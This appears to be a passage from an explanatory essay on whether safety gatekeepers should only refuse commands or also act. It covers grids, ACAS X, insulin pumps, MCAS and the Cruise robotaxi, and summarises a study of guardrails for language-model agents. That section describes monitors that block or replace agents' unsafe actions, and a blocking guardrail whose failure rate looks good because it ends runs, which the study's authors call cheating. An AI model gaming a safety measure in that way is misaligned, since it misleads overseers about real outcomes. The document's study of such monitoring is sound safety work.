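In the earlier illustration, losing a gigawatt leaves 4.8 seconds before the frequency reaches its limit. Suppose the gatekeeper needs 0.5 seconds to detect the failure and 1.0 second to check its planned response, and the breakers need another 0.3 seconds to open. The response takes effect after 1.8 seconds, when the frequency has fallen to 49.55 Hz, with 3.0 seconds to spare.

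If only the check becomes slower, the margin shrinks by the same amount:

| Time to check | Breakers open after | Frequency by then | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 1.8 s | 49.55 Hz | 3.0 s |
| 2.0 s | 2.8 s | 49.30 Hz | 2.0 s |
| 3.0 s | 3.8 s | 49.05 Hz | 1.0 s |
| 4.0 s | 4.8 s | 48.80 Hz | none |
| 5.0 s | 5.8 s | 48.55 Hz | 1.0 s too late |

A check that takes 4 seconds is useless here, even if its result is always correct. The time available for the check also depends on the emergency. If two gigawatts failed and the remaining machines stored the same energy, the frequency would fall twice as fast and reach the limit in 2.4 seconds. The original 1.8 seconds would then leave 0.6, and the check could take at most 1.6 seconds. Larger emergencies probably also take longer to analyse, because more equipment is behaving abnormally.

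A veto-only gatekeeper that runs out of time to check a command can refuse it without breaking its guarantee. A gatekeeper that can act has no such fallback, because it may cut off customers by mistake if it acts before the check is complete, and the grid's frequency keeps falling if it waits.

Engineers can avoid the choice by doing the slow part beforehand. While the grid is still working normally, the gatekeeper could work out a response to each possible failure, have it checked and store it. A grid with 200 large power stations and lines has 200 possible single failures, so checking the responses would take 200 seconds at one second each. It also has 19,900 possible pairs of failures. Checking those would take about five and a half hours, by which time demand and weather will have changed. A hundred computers could check the pairs in under four minutes, but combinations of three or more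 failures soon become too numerous even for that.

Proofs can also be prepared for reusable parts. In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues describe a controller that switches between control sequences from a collection. Its objectives can change during operation, and the proofs guarantee that it stays safe indefinitely as long as the model's assumptions hold. Such a controller doesn't have to find a new proof in an emergency, but it still has to establish that the proof it relies on applies to its current situation.

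### Acting between two readings

A computer that reads its sensors once a second can miss a danger that develops between readings. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents an enforcer that predicts how the system will move until the next reading and can insert a command at any moment before then. Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with discrete commands. A hybrid automaton describes one as a set of modes, such as "accelerate" and "cruise". Each mode has its own equations of motion, limits within which the system may stay in that mode, and conditions for switching to another.

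In their example, a car with a faulty cruise control follows another car travelling at a steady 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and must stay more than 10 metres behind it. The faulty car starts 95 metres behind, at 10 metres per second. Its controller issues one command a second, and too many of those commands are to accelerate. Without the enforcer, the car eventually gets closer than 10 metres to the one ahead.

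The enforcer delays the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds, until the gap has grown to 100 metres. At 5.22 seconds the gap shrinks below 100 metres again and the controller has sent no command that would help, so the enforcer inserts a command to cruise. It suppresses another acceleration at 9 seconds. At 10.67 seconds, with the gap down to 70 metres, it inserts a command to slow down. After 15 seconds the car is 56 metres behind and still slowing.

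Sarwar and colleagues derive the limits for each mode from a curve that gives the highest safe speed at each distance:

v_safe = √(v_f² + 2K(d − 10)),

where v_f is the speed of the car in front, K the strongest possible braking (6 metres per second squared) and d the gap in metres. At 70 metres, this gives about 30 metres per second. The formula is itself cautious, because it leaves out the distance the car in front covers while the other one brakes.

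The enforcer slowed the car down when it was travelling at only 19.4 metres per second. The car didn't need to slow down at that moment to keep a distance of 10 metres, but the automaton required it. Sarwar and colleagues prove that the enforcer never interferes with behaviour that meets the specification, but the specification here is the automaton, whose limits are stricter than the distance requires. Such a proof therefore rules out unnecessary interventions only to the extent that the engineers have correctly specified when intervention is needed.

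They also give a condition for when an enforcer can exist. From every acceptable state, some action must lead to another acceptable state. This condition concerns whether a remedy is available, whereas Basin and colleagues asked whether a veto-only monitor controls the events that complete a violation. Taken literally, the condition is too weak, because continuing the previous command counts as an action, and at the instant it is chosen it leaves an acceptable state unchanged. A car 11 metres behind another and closing at high speed would meet the condition even though braking could not prevent a collision. The condition has to apply to states from which the system can stay acceptable, like those in the winning region that Alshiekh and colleagues compute for their shields.

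In the test, the enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds on average to respond to a command, which is fast enough for a car that receives one command a second. But proving that the enforcer always meets a deadline requires knowing its longest possible response time, which one 15-second sequence of commands can't establish. The method also works only for types of automata in which an algorithm can compute which states the system might reach. Sarwar and colleagues leave noisy sensors, adversaries and obligations to future work.

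### ACAS X

Aviation offers a much larger test of these methods. The US Federal Aviation Administration began developing ACAS X to replace the collision-avoidance system that large passenger aircraft carry. ACAS X tells the pilot to change or keep the aircraft's vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

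ACAS X has two main kinds of advisory. A preventive advisory, such as "do not climb", rules out some of the pilot's options. A corrective advisory, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", requires a manoeuvre. This resembles the difference between a veto and an intervention, but a preventive advisory can also require the pilot to act. A pilot who is already climbing has to level off to obey "do not climb".

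ACAS X chooses its advice from an enormous table of scores. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process and computed the scores with a large penalty for each near collision and a small one for each advisory to pilots. The small penalty discourages needless advisories and so makes false alarms rarer, but there is no proven limit on their number.

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the system's developers to verify its advice to pilots. They couldn't prove that near collisions never happen, because two aircraft flying straight at each other may already be too close for any manoeuvre to prevent one. Instead, they worked out a safe region for each advisory, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will avoid the other aircraft.

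The slowest climb that still counts as compliance is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of free fall until the aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, and then hold that rate. An aircraft that complies will always be at or above this path, so an intruder is safe if it stays below or to the side of the path by at least the distances that define a near collision.

If both aircraft are flying level at the same height, the pilot takes 3.1 seconds to reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) and gains 39 feet in that time. Gaining the required 100 feet takes 5.6 seconds in total. The model allows another 5 seconds for the pilot to react, so the advisory must come about 10.6 seconds before the intruder is within 500 feet horizontally. If the aircraft approach each other at 1,000 feet per second, they are still about two miles apart when the advisory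 must come.

Jeannin and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that no near collision occurs in their model as long as every advisory is issued inside its safe region. They then tested the advice in the ACAS X table against these regions at all 648,591,384,375 points. Assuming that pilots take 3 seconds to react, they found that at 97.7 per cent of the points either the advice passed the test or no other advisory would have. At the other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion points, the advice failed although a provably safe alternative existed.

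In one of these counterexamples, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. An intruder 4,000 feet away horizontally and 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate. The horizontal distance shrinks by 180 feet per second, so one aircraft will be directly above the other after about 22 seconds. If neither pilot does anything, they will have passed through the same altitude by then and will be about 1,000 feet apart. ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. The pilot levels off after gaining another 155 feet, the intruder descends 1,111 feet, and they pass only about 66 feet apart. An advisory that only restricted the pilot turned a safe encounter into a near collision. The developers traced the fault mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table and began improving them.

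ACAS X can also wait too long to give advice. In another counterexample, two aircraft 17,500 feet apart approach each other at 2,350 feet per second, which leaves 7.4 seconds. The table gives no advice. The pilot needs 3 seconds to react, so even an order to descend one second later would come too late.

Most of the 15 billion counterexamples are less alarming. ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it if the aircraft keep approaching, but the test assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory for ever. The developers objected that this was too restrictive. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore defines an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. Under this test, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, or at most 0.14 per cent of the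 table, depending on how quickly and sharply pilots respond.

In one of the remaining cases, both aircraft are descending and ACAS X tells the pilot to keep descending at 2,000 feet per minute. The fastest descent it could order afterwards is 2,500 feet per minute, which adds only about 8 feet of separation each second, too little to get clear. An early order to climb would have worked. Each later order to descend would help a little, so a test that only checked whether the action was in the right direction would miss the problem.

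These results cover only some of what must be proved before a gatekeeper may intervene. They concern whether advice takes effect in time and prevents a collision with one intruder, assuming perfect sensors. Dangers that the manoeuvre itself might cause, such as flying into the ground or a third aircraft, are mostly handled by other parts of ACAS X, which the comparison left out. Jeannin and colleagues also tested the advice only at the points of the table, while ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. In about 11 to 14 billion cases, no available advisory passed even the more lenient test. Some of these cases may still be survivable, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

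The proofs also applied only to an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) removed this restriction by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre too. As with shields, giving the opponent more freedom leaves fewer situations in which a good outcome can be guaranteed.

Jeannin and colleagues suggest building the safe regions into ACAS X itself. One option is to check each advisory just before it reaches the pilot and replace any that falls outside its safe region, as a safety shield would. The table would still determine most of the balance between safety and unnecessary alerts, and the proved regions would limit the damage from its mistakes.

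### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

ACAS X leaves the flying to the pilot, but the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over the controls of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. As long as the path clears the ground by a sufficient margin, the system does nothing. When the margin is about to disappear, it flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot, who can also override it.

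A rough calculation shows how long the system can wait before acting. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height a second. In a pull-up at 5 g, about 4 g bends the path upwards, so the aircraft follows an arc with a radius of roughly 1,020 metres. It loses 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres, before it is level. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 100 metres, so the system has to start at about 240 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the aircraft's position.

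If the system started two seconds earlier, it would add 200 metres of safety, but fighter pilots fly low on purpose. A pilot at 440 metres may well intend to pull up, and the system can't detect that intention. A pilot who meant to pull up would normally have begun by 240 metres. Waiting until the last moment therefore lets the system act on the aircraft's path and the ground below, without having to guess what the pilot intends. But waiting also uses up nearly all of the timing margin, and starting even half a second late leaves the aircraft 50 metres lower.

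The designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot's mission, and only then to avoid collisions, even though preventing crashes is its purpose. If the system fails to act, the pilot is in the same position as in an aircraft without it. An unnecessary pull-up, however, could injure the crew or cause a crash, and pilots who don't trust the system may switch it off. The ranking determines which of the two implications takes priority when they conflict. This ranking would be harder to defend on a grid that has 4.8 seconds left and nobody else able to respond.

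The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014 and has credited it with saving about a dozen pilots and nearly as many aircraft. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled his F-16 out of a steep dive. A veto could not have saved him, because an unconscious pilot gives no commands to refuse. But the count of rescues leaves out unwanted pull-ups, which the designers rank as the more serious kind of failure. The system also depends on its map, which won't show a radio mast built after the last survey.

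## Trials that compare refusing with acting

The US Air Force's count of rescued pilots has no control group, so it can't show how much the authority to act added. Trials of insulin pumps come much closer, because researchers have randomly assigned patients either to pumps that can only stop delivering insulin or to pumps that can also deliver more of it.

### Insulin pumps as gatekeepers

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. A pump worn on the body delivers a small, steady dose, and the patient orders larger doses at meals. Too much insulin can push blood sugar so low that the patient has a seizure or falls into a coma. Too little lets blood sugar rise, which damages the body over the years. A complete lack of insulin can, within hours, cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

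A suspend-only insulin pump has something like a veto. It withholds the dose set by the patient's settings when a sensor under the skin shows that blood sugar is too low or soon will be. It can't give extra insulin when a meal or an illness raises blood sugar, and it can't remove insulin that is already in the body.

An acting pump can suspend delivery too, but it can also increase the trickle and give extra doses the patient didn't order. So it could cause the danger that suspension is meant to prevent.

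### What suspension achieves

*Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) compared suspending insulin with not suspending it. All 247 patients had at least two episodes of low blood sugar at night during a two-week run-in. For three months, 121 used pumps that stopped insulin for up to two hours when the sensor read 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl) or less. The other 126 used pumps and sensors without this feature.

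Patients with the suspending pumps had 1.5 night-time episodes of low blood sugar a week, against 2.2 in the control group. A measure that combines the depth and length of the episodes was 37.5 per cent lower. Average blood sugar, which doctors estimate from the sugar attached to red blood cells (HbA1c), hardly changed in either group, so the veto did not measurably make high blood sugar worse.

Four patients had a severe episode, meaning a coma, a seizure or a need for medical help, and all four were in the control group. Even if suspension made no difference, all four would fall in the control group about one time in 15. For one of the four, the sensor never read below 76 mg/dl, so a pump set to stop at 70 would not have stopped.

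The designers limited each refusal to two hours because a pump that never resumed would eventually leave the patient without insulin. Bergenstal and colleagues examined 1,438 nights or parts of nights on which the pump stayed off for the full two hours. At the end of the two hours, a third of the glucose readings were still below 70, presumably because insulin delivered earlier was still working. Two hours after delivery resumed, a quarter were above 200. Some of these patients may have eaten in the meantime, but the trial didn't record meals.

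Medtronic, which makes the pumps, paid for the trial and took part in the analysis. Later evidence is broader but still has this problem. The 2023 systematic review *Utility and precision evidence of technology* found 11 studies of suspend-only systems, ten of them randomised, with 1,130 participants in total. Manufacturers funded five of the trials and gave equipment or other support to three more.

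### What acting adds

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) first compared an acting pump with ordinary pumps, in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. Among the 112 patients with the acting pump, time in the target blood glucose range (70 to 180 mg/dl) rose from 61 to 71 per cent of the day. It stayed at 59 per cent among the 56 patients in the control group. The acting pump can also refuse, by suspending insulin delivery, so this trial couldn't separate the benefit of acting from the benefit of refusing.

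A second trial, reported in *Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Beck and Raghinaru, 2020), compared closed-loop control (CLC), which can act, with predictive low-glucose suspend (PLGS), which can only stop insulin when it predicts low blood sugar. The trial took 109 of the patients who had just spent six months on closed-loop control and randomly assigned 54 to keep it and 55 to switch to the suspend-only system. Both groups used the same model of pump and the same sensor for 13 weeks, so the systems differed only in what the software was allowed to do.

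| Average share of the day | Group | Before the first trial | Last 13 weeks of the first trial (all on the acting pump) | 13 weeks of the second trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In range (70–180 mg/dl) | Kept the acting pump | 59.1% | 71.1% | 67.6% |
| | Switched to suspend-only | 61.8% | 70.0% | 60.4% |
| Too high (above 180) | Kept the acting pump | 38% | 28% | 31% |
| | Switched to suspend-only | 34% | 28% | 38% |
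| Too low (below 70) | Kept the acting pump | 3.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| | Switched to suspend-only | 3.9% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

After adjustment for differences between the patients, the acting pump kept people's blood sugar in range for an extra 5.9 per cent of the day, or about 85 minutes (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 8.3 per cent). Almost all of the improvement came from less time with high blood sugar. Both groups spent roughly 25 minutes a day below range, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance.

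The patients who switched therefore lost the acting pump's benefits for high blood sugar but kept most of its benefits for low blood sugar. This is roughly what one would expect, because insulin only lowers blood sugar, so withholding it can help prevent lows but not highs.

Neither group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis. The suspend-only group had three milder episodes of high blood sugar with raised ketones, the acids that cause ketoacidosis, and the acting group had none. But two of the three happened because the tubing that carries insulin into the body had failed, a problem that pump software can't overcome.

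That trial may have been unfair to the suspend-only pump, because its users had just spent six months with a pump that corrected high blood sugar for them and may have got out of the habit of doing it themselves. *Improved Glycemic Outcomes With Medtronic MiniMed Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Delivery* (Collyns, Meier and Betts, 2021) avoided this problem by recruiting people who had never used automated delivery. Each participant used an acting pump and a suspend-only pump from another manufacturer for four weeks each, in random order. Time in range was again higher with the acting pump, at 70.4 per cent, and time below 70 mg/dl was slightly lower.

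### A fault in the acting pump

In March 2019, the investigators had to switch off the acting pump's automatic mode because of a software error. Brown and colleagues report that the error sometimes stopped insulin for up to several hours or gave a wrong dose when delivery restarted. The manufacturer, Tandem Diabetes Care, traced the error to how the pump handled sensor data under specific conditions, which could distort its predictions of blood sugar. The company acknowledged an increased risk of low blood sugar but reported that no patient had been notably harmed.

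The patients kept using their pumps with preset delivery until a software update arrived. In the second trial, the wait lasted about four weeks and affected 50 of the 54 people in the acting group. The group's results in the table include those weeks. Excluding those weeks increases the acting pump's advantage in time in range from 5.9 to 7.5 per cent of the day.

A suspend-only pump with a similar error could also have stopped insulin for hours, but it could not have given a dose nobody ordered. Tandem said that finding rare anomalies is a main reason for running larger trials. That is reasonable, but it also means that patients were wearing the pump when the fault was found. Small trials can't rule out rare disasters. Across the two trials, Brown and colleagues observed the acting group for about 70 patient-years, including the weeks with the automatic mode off, and saw no severe episodes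 of low blood sugar. That result is still compatible with a true rate of one episode every 23 patient-years.

### What carries over to other gatekeepers

The pump trials support the theory of what a veto can enforce. A pump that can only suspend insulin helps with low blood sugar because insulin causes it. But the pump can't block meals, illness or the body's own sugar production, which cause high blood sugar, just as a grid's gatekeeper can't block a breakdown.

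The choice of measure matters for AI gatekeepers too. If Brown and colleagues had counted only low blood sugar, the two systems would have tied, and the authority to give insulin would have looked like a risk with no benefit. Low blood sugar is a natural measure for testing a suspend-only pump, and it was the primary outcome in seven of the eight main reports in the 2023 review. Dalrymple's sample limit on harm favours a gatekeeper that can only refuse in the same way.

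The acting pump caused no more low blood sugar than the suspend-only pump, but this result is harder to apply to other gatekeepers. Blood sugar changes over minutes and hours, so a pump can give a small dose, watch the effect and adjust. Researchers know a good deal about how the body responds to insulin and can test a pump's software against that knowledge. A patient who feels unwell can eat sugar. The gatekeeper in the grid illustration had only 4.8 seconds, and disconnecting a gigawatt of customers is a large intervention.

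Nobody was attacking the pumps in these trials, either. The sensors were imperfect (those in the 2013 trial were off by 13.6 per cent on average), but nobody had chosen their errors to cause harm. An attacker who could falsify the readings could make an acting pump deliver an overdose, but could at worst make a suspend-only pump withhold insulin or fail to withhold it.

The evidence for the acting pump is also statistical, since it comes from trials rather than from a proof that the software meets a specification. Trials work well for blood sugar because every patient has high and low readings every week, which gives researchers a lot of data in 13 weeks. A country has one power grid, and serious failures may be years apart. Engineers can't randomly assign a hundred grids to two kinds of gatekeeper, so they have to rely much more on models and simulations.

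### Stopping or steering an AI agent

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) compared blocking with acting in simulations of AI agents. Most guardrails for language models classify outputs as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. Pandya and colleagues trained a guardrail, ReGuard, that replaces dangerous actions with safer ones.

In the main test, a language model steers a simulated car past two round obstacles on a road three metres wide. The model reads a text description of the scene and chooses to steer left, go straight or steer right. The car moves at a constant speed and has no brakes. A run succeeds if the car reaches the far end, and fails if it hits an obstacle or leaves the road.

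For each possible action a in a situation z, ReGuard estimates

Q(z, a) = the largest value, over all ways of steering afterwards, of the smallest future distance to a crash.

The distance is negative in a crash. Suppose going straight would lead to −0.1 metres even with the best later steering, while steering left now would keep the car 0.3 metres clear. If the agent proposes to go straight, ReGuard steers left instead. The situations in which some action has a positive Q correspond to the winning region of a safety shield, but ReGuard learns them by trial and error and can get them wrong, and Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee.

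They first let each system do all of the steering, to find out how well it could recover from danger.

| System in control | Reaches the far end | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Controller that knows the exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
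| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |

ReGuard outscored GPT-5 despite being a fine-tuned version of a model with only a billion parameters. But it had trained for 66 hours on this road, where the obstacles never move, while GPT-5 had only a prompt. The larger models are also at least a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones could do.

Pandya and colleagues then had guardrails monitor other language models and intervene only when they detected danger. For the blocking guardrail, they trained an equivalent of Llama Guard, a well-known output filter, to recognise actions that would cause a crash in the next step. When it detected one, it stopped the run.

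The blocking guardrail had the lowest failure rate. Pandya and colleagues call this cheating, because a stopped run can't end in a crash, whereas a real car would keep moving. For example, if an unguarded agent completes 30 of 100 runs and crashes in the other 70, a guardrail that ends those 70 just before impact has a failure rate of zero, but still only 30 cars arrive. The actual results were roughly like this. Agents with the blocking guardrail completed no more runs than unguarded agents, and every agent tested completed the most runs with ReGuard.

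ReGuard can act, but it also looks further ahead than the blocking guardrail, so the authority to act may not explain the difference by itself. Pandya and colleagues gave the blocking guardrail a recovery policy that had succeeded in 81.9 per cent of runs when it did all the steering. The combination did little better than blocking alone, because a monitor that looks only one step ahead hands over control too late to steer away. They did not test ReGuard's foresight with only the power to stop. We would learn little from that test in this simulation, where stopping carries no penalty, but the combination might do quite well in a car with brakes.

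ReGuard detected only 56 per cent of the actions that would lead to a crash even with it steering afterwards. It overestimated its ability to recover from the others and let them through.

In the second task, a shopping agent had a cart that exceeded its 50-dollar budget and could remove at most five items before an automatic checkout. ReGuard got the total under budget for seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without any special training. The small Llama models succeeded with four or five. With only eight carts, these differences mean little. Refusing would not work in this task because the checkout is automatic, but the checkout would be easier to change than the gatekeeper. In an ordinary online shop, a gatekeeper could refuse the checkout, and nobody would lose any money.

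In the last task, ReGuard could only give advice to a driver, played by another language model. Its prompt already contained the correct steering choice, so the task tested whether it could speak at the right moments and persuade the driver. When it spoke only when it detected danger, successful runs rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent and failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. In the remaining runs, the car neither crashed nor arrived. With a driver that listened only to urgent warnings, failures fell much less, from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent.

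When ReGuard advised the ordinary driver at every step, 84.9 per cent of runs succeeded, compared with 82.4 per cent for the untrained version of the same small model. Both had the correct answer in their prompts, so most of the benefit apparently came from passing that answer on at every step. Waiting for the monitor to detect danger lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points, perhaps because the monitor overestimated what it could still put right.

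## How protective action causes harm

ReGuard's mistakes hurt nobody because its cars were simulated. A gatekeeper that acts on a real system will also make mistakes, many of them in response to threats that don't exist.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a threat is present in 1 of every 10,000 hours, and a detector raises the alarm in 99 per cent of hours with a threat and 0.1 per cent of hours without one. In a million hours, it catches 99 of the 100 threats and raises about 1,000 false alarms in the other 999,900 hours. Only 99 of its roughly 1,099 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are real.

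A gatekeeper that responds to every alarm therefore acts about 11 times for each threat it catches. This is worthwhile only if the loss that a response averts when the threat is real is more than about 11 times the cost of one response. If disconnecting customers costs £1 million each time, it has to avert more than about £11 million of losses in a real emergency.

To put this generally, let b be the share of hours with a threat, d the share of threats the detector catches, and f the share of quiet hours with a false alarm. The probability that an alarm is real is

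p = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

A response costs C for certain and saves eL with probability p, so it pays if p × eL > C. Dividing both sides by pC gives

eL / C > 1/p = 1 + (1 − b)f / (bd).

The last term is the number of false alarms for each real alarm, which is 10.1 in the example. Halving f halves it, but improving d from 99 to 100 per cent barely changes it. If threats become ten times rarer, this ratio rises to 101.

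*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same calculation for a small computer network. It assumes a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten entries. Even if a detector misses nothing, only two-thirds of its alarms are real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 1,000, about 2 per cent are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them. His figures were assumptions, and detectors have changed since 1999, but the same formula still applies.

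False alarms don't make an automatic gatekeeper less responsive, but people affected by them may lose patience. If a response costs £1 million and averts a £500 million blackout, the rule clearly favours responding, even though ten responses in eleven are mistakes. Customers who have lost power ten times for nothing may still demand that the operator switch the gatekeeper off.

Engineers can also make the detector stricter. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 70 of the 100 threats but raises just 10 false alarms. If eL is 16 times C, the original setting has a net gain of 99 × 16C − 1,099C = 485C. The stricter one has a net gain of 70 × 16C − 80C = 1,040C, more than twice as much. The original setting needs 1,019 extra responses to catch 29 extra threats, so it is the better choice only if eL exceeds about 35C. *An Evaluation of the Minimum Expected Cost Metric for Intrusion Detection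 Systems* assesses this method of finding the setting with the lowest expected cost.

Waiting can also help. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. In the example, a second detector with independent errors would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and about one of the 1,000 false ones, so 99 per cent of confirmed alarms would be real. This doesn't work if both detectors rely on the same faulty sensor, or if the loss happens while the gatekeeper waits.

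### When an action can be undone

The rule so far assumes that a mistaken response costs as much as a justified one. If someone discovers the mistake and reverses the action, only part of the cost remains. Let r be the cost of a mistaken response as a multiple of C. Acting then pays if

eL / C > 1 + r(1 − b)f / (bd).

| Mistaken response | r | eL must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully reversible at no cost | 0 | C |
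| Mostly reversible | 0.1 | 2C |
| Irreversible | 1 | 11.1C |
| Harm keeps growing until someone stops it | 10 | 102C |

A gatekeeper that can easily reverse its mistakes can therefore reasonably act on much weaker evidence. But r depends on the action, how quickly people notice a mistake, and whether the reversal works. Reconnecting a household after ten minutes undoes most of the harm, but reconnecting a factory might not if the metal in its furnaces has already set.

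The same rule applies to refusals, with C as the harm from blocking a command. On many systems this harm is small and the agent can propose the command again a minute later, so r is small too. This is a good reason to let a gatekeeper refuse on weak evidence, except where inaction does damage quickly, as in the Iberian blackout.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS was flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could lower the aircraft's nose without a command from the pilots. False sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed. The crashes killed 346 people, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*, a summary of an international review of how the aircraft was certified.

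MCAS was meant to give the controls a familiar feel when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. AVweb's *Lion Air* reports the Indonesian investigation's finding that the sensor that triggered MCAS on the Lion Air aircraft was wrong by 21 degrees.

The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one. According to the investigators' findings, quoted by AirInsight, Boeing made a mistake in estimating the risk. It treated the loss of one sensor and a false reading as independent events and judged the combination extremely improbable, but a false reading alone could trigger MCAS. As an invented example, suppose each event happens once in 100,000 flight hours. A fleet that flies a million hours a year would experience the combination once in 10,000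 years, but a false reading ten times a year.

Boeing had limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, and Bellamy (2019) reports that the company raised this limit to 2.5 degrees late in development. But the limit applied to each activation separately. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022) later listed the repeated commands as a safety issue in itself. The FAA explains that whenever the pilots corrected the stabiliser with their electric trim switches and let go, MCAS reset and commanded the nose down again after five seconds. If the pilots reversed 2 degrees of every 2.5, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of position after five activations.

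A joint review by several countries' aviation authorities, quoted in Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), found that Boeing had considered several false activations no worse than one, assuming that the crew would fully correct each of them. Boeing relied on the pilots to keep the rule's r small, but every correction led to another activation.

The pilots could stop MCAS altogether with two cutout switches. A crew on the same aircraft had done this the day before the Lion Air crash, then kept flying by turning the trim wheel by hand. They didn't report the fault fully, so the next crew didn't know about it. The next crew's manual and training didn't mention MCAS either, according to the Indonesian committee's statement in HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots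 contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. They were also dealing with several other alerts and calls from air traffic control.

A version of MCAS that could only veto commands could not have pushed the nose down, so these two accidents would not have happened in this way. But the same false reading would have made it block the pilots' commands to raise the nose while the aircraft was still close to the ground. If the pilots couldn't override it, the aircraft might have crashed anyway. A warning light would have avoided both dangers, but it could not have done what MCAS was designed to do.

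The FAA still allowed MCAS to act but restricted it. After the revised software activates because the sensors show a high angle of attack, it can't activate again until the angle has fallen. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, operators also had to install an alert that tells pilots when the two sensors disagree.

### The Cruise robotaxi

MCAS acted when nothing was wrong. The Cruise robotaxi that injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 was responding to a real collision but had misjudged what kind. The fullest account is a 2024 report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which includes a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. Cruise commissioned and paid for both, and Exponent relied on Cruise's data.

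A human-driven car hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless car, which hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. The driverless car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It started moving again 0.05 seconds later to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet.

A wrong classification triggered this second movement. Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over according to the type of collision, and it recorded this one as a side impact. Just before the impact, the woman was so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect little more than a raised leg, on the side towards the next lane. A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but the map misplaced the edge of that lane.

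The software had no rule that limited the movement to a distance known to be clear. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. It stopped earlier because the woman's body held back one of the wheels, and the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a fault. This reaction probably spared her worse injuries, though it wasn't meant to detect people.

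Nobody was in the car to override it. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them. He suspects that the designers were under pressure not to block traffic, since stranded Cruise cars had already drawn a lot of criticism.

In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Collisions with pedestrians are also rare; by Quinn Emanuel's account, this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. Once a collision has happened, the decision to pull over should depend on the chance that someone is under the car, not on the rate per mile. If that chance is even 1 in 50, pulling over at once is justified only if it averts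 more than a fiftieth of the harm of dragging a person. Waiting half a minute on a city street would rarely do that much harm.

A veto-only gatekeeper would have prevented the dragging if it had refused all movement after a collision until a person approved it. A veto-only gatekeeper that relied on the same faulty classification would have let the car pull over. Refusing all movement could cause harm in other situations, for instance if a car stops on a railway crossing or if many cars stop at once, as Waymo's did in the power cut. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, according to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, for a software update that would have kept the car stationary in this case.

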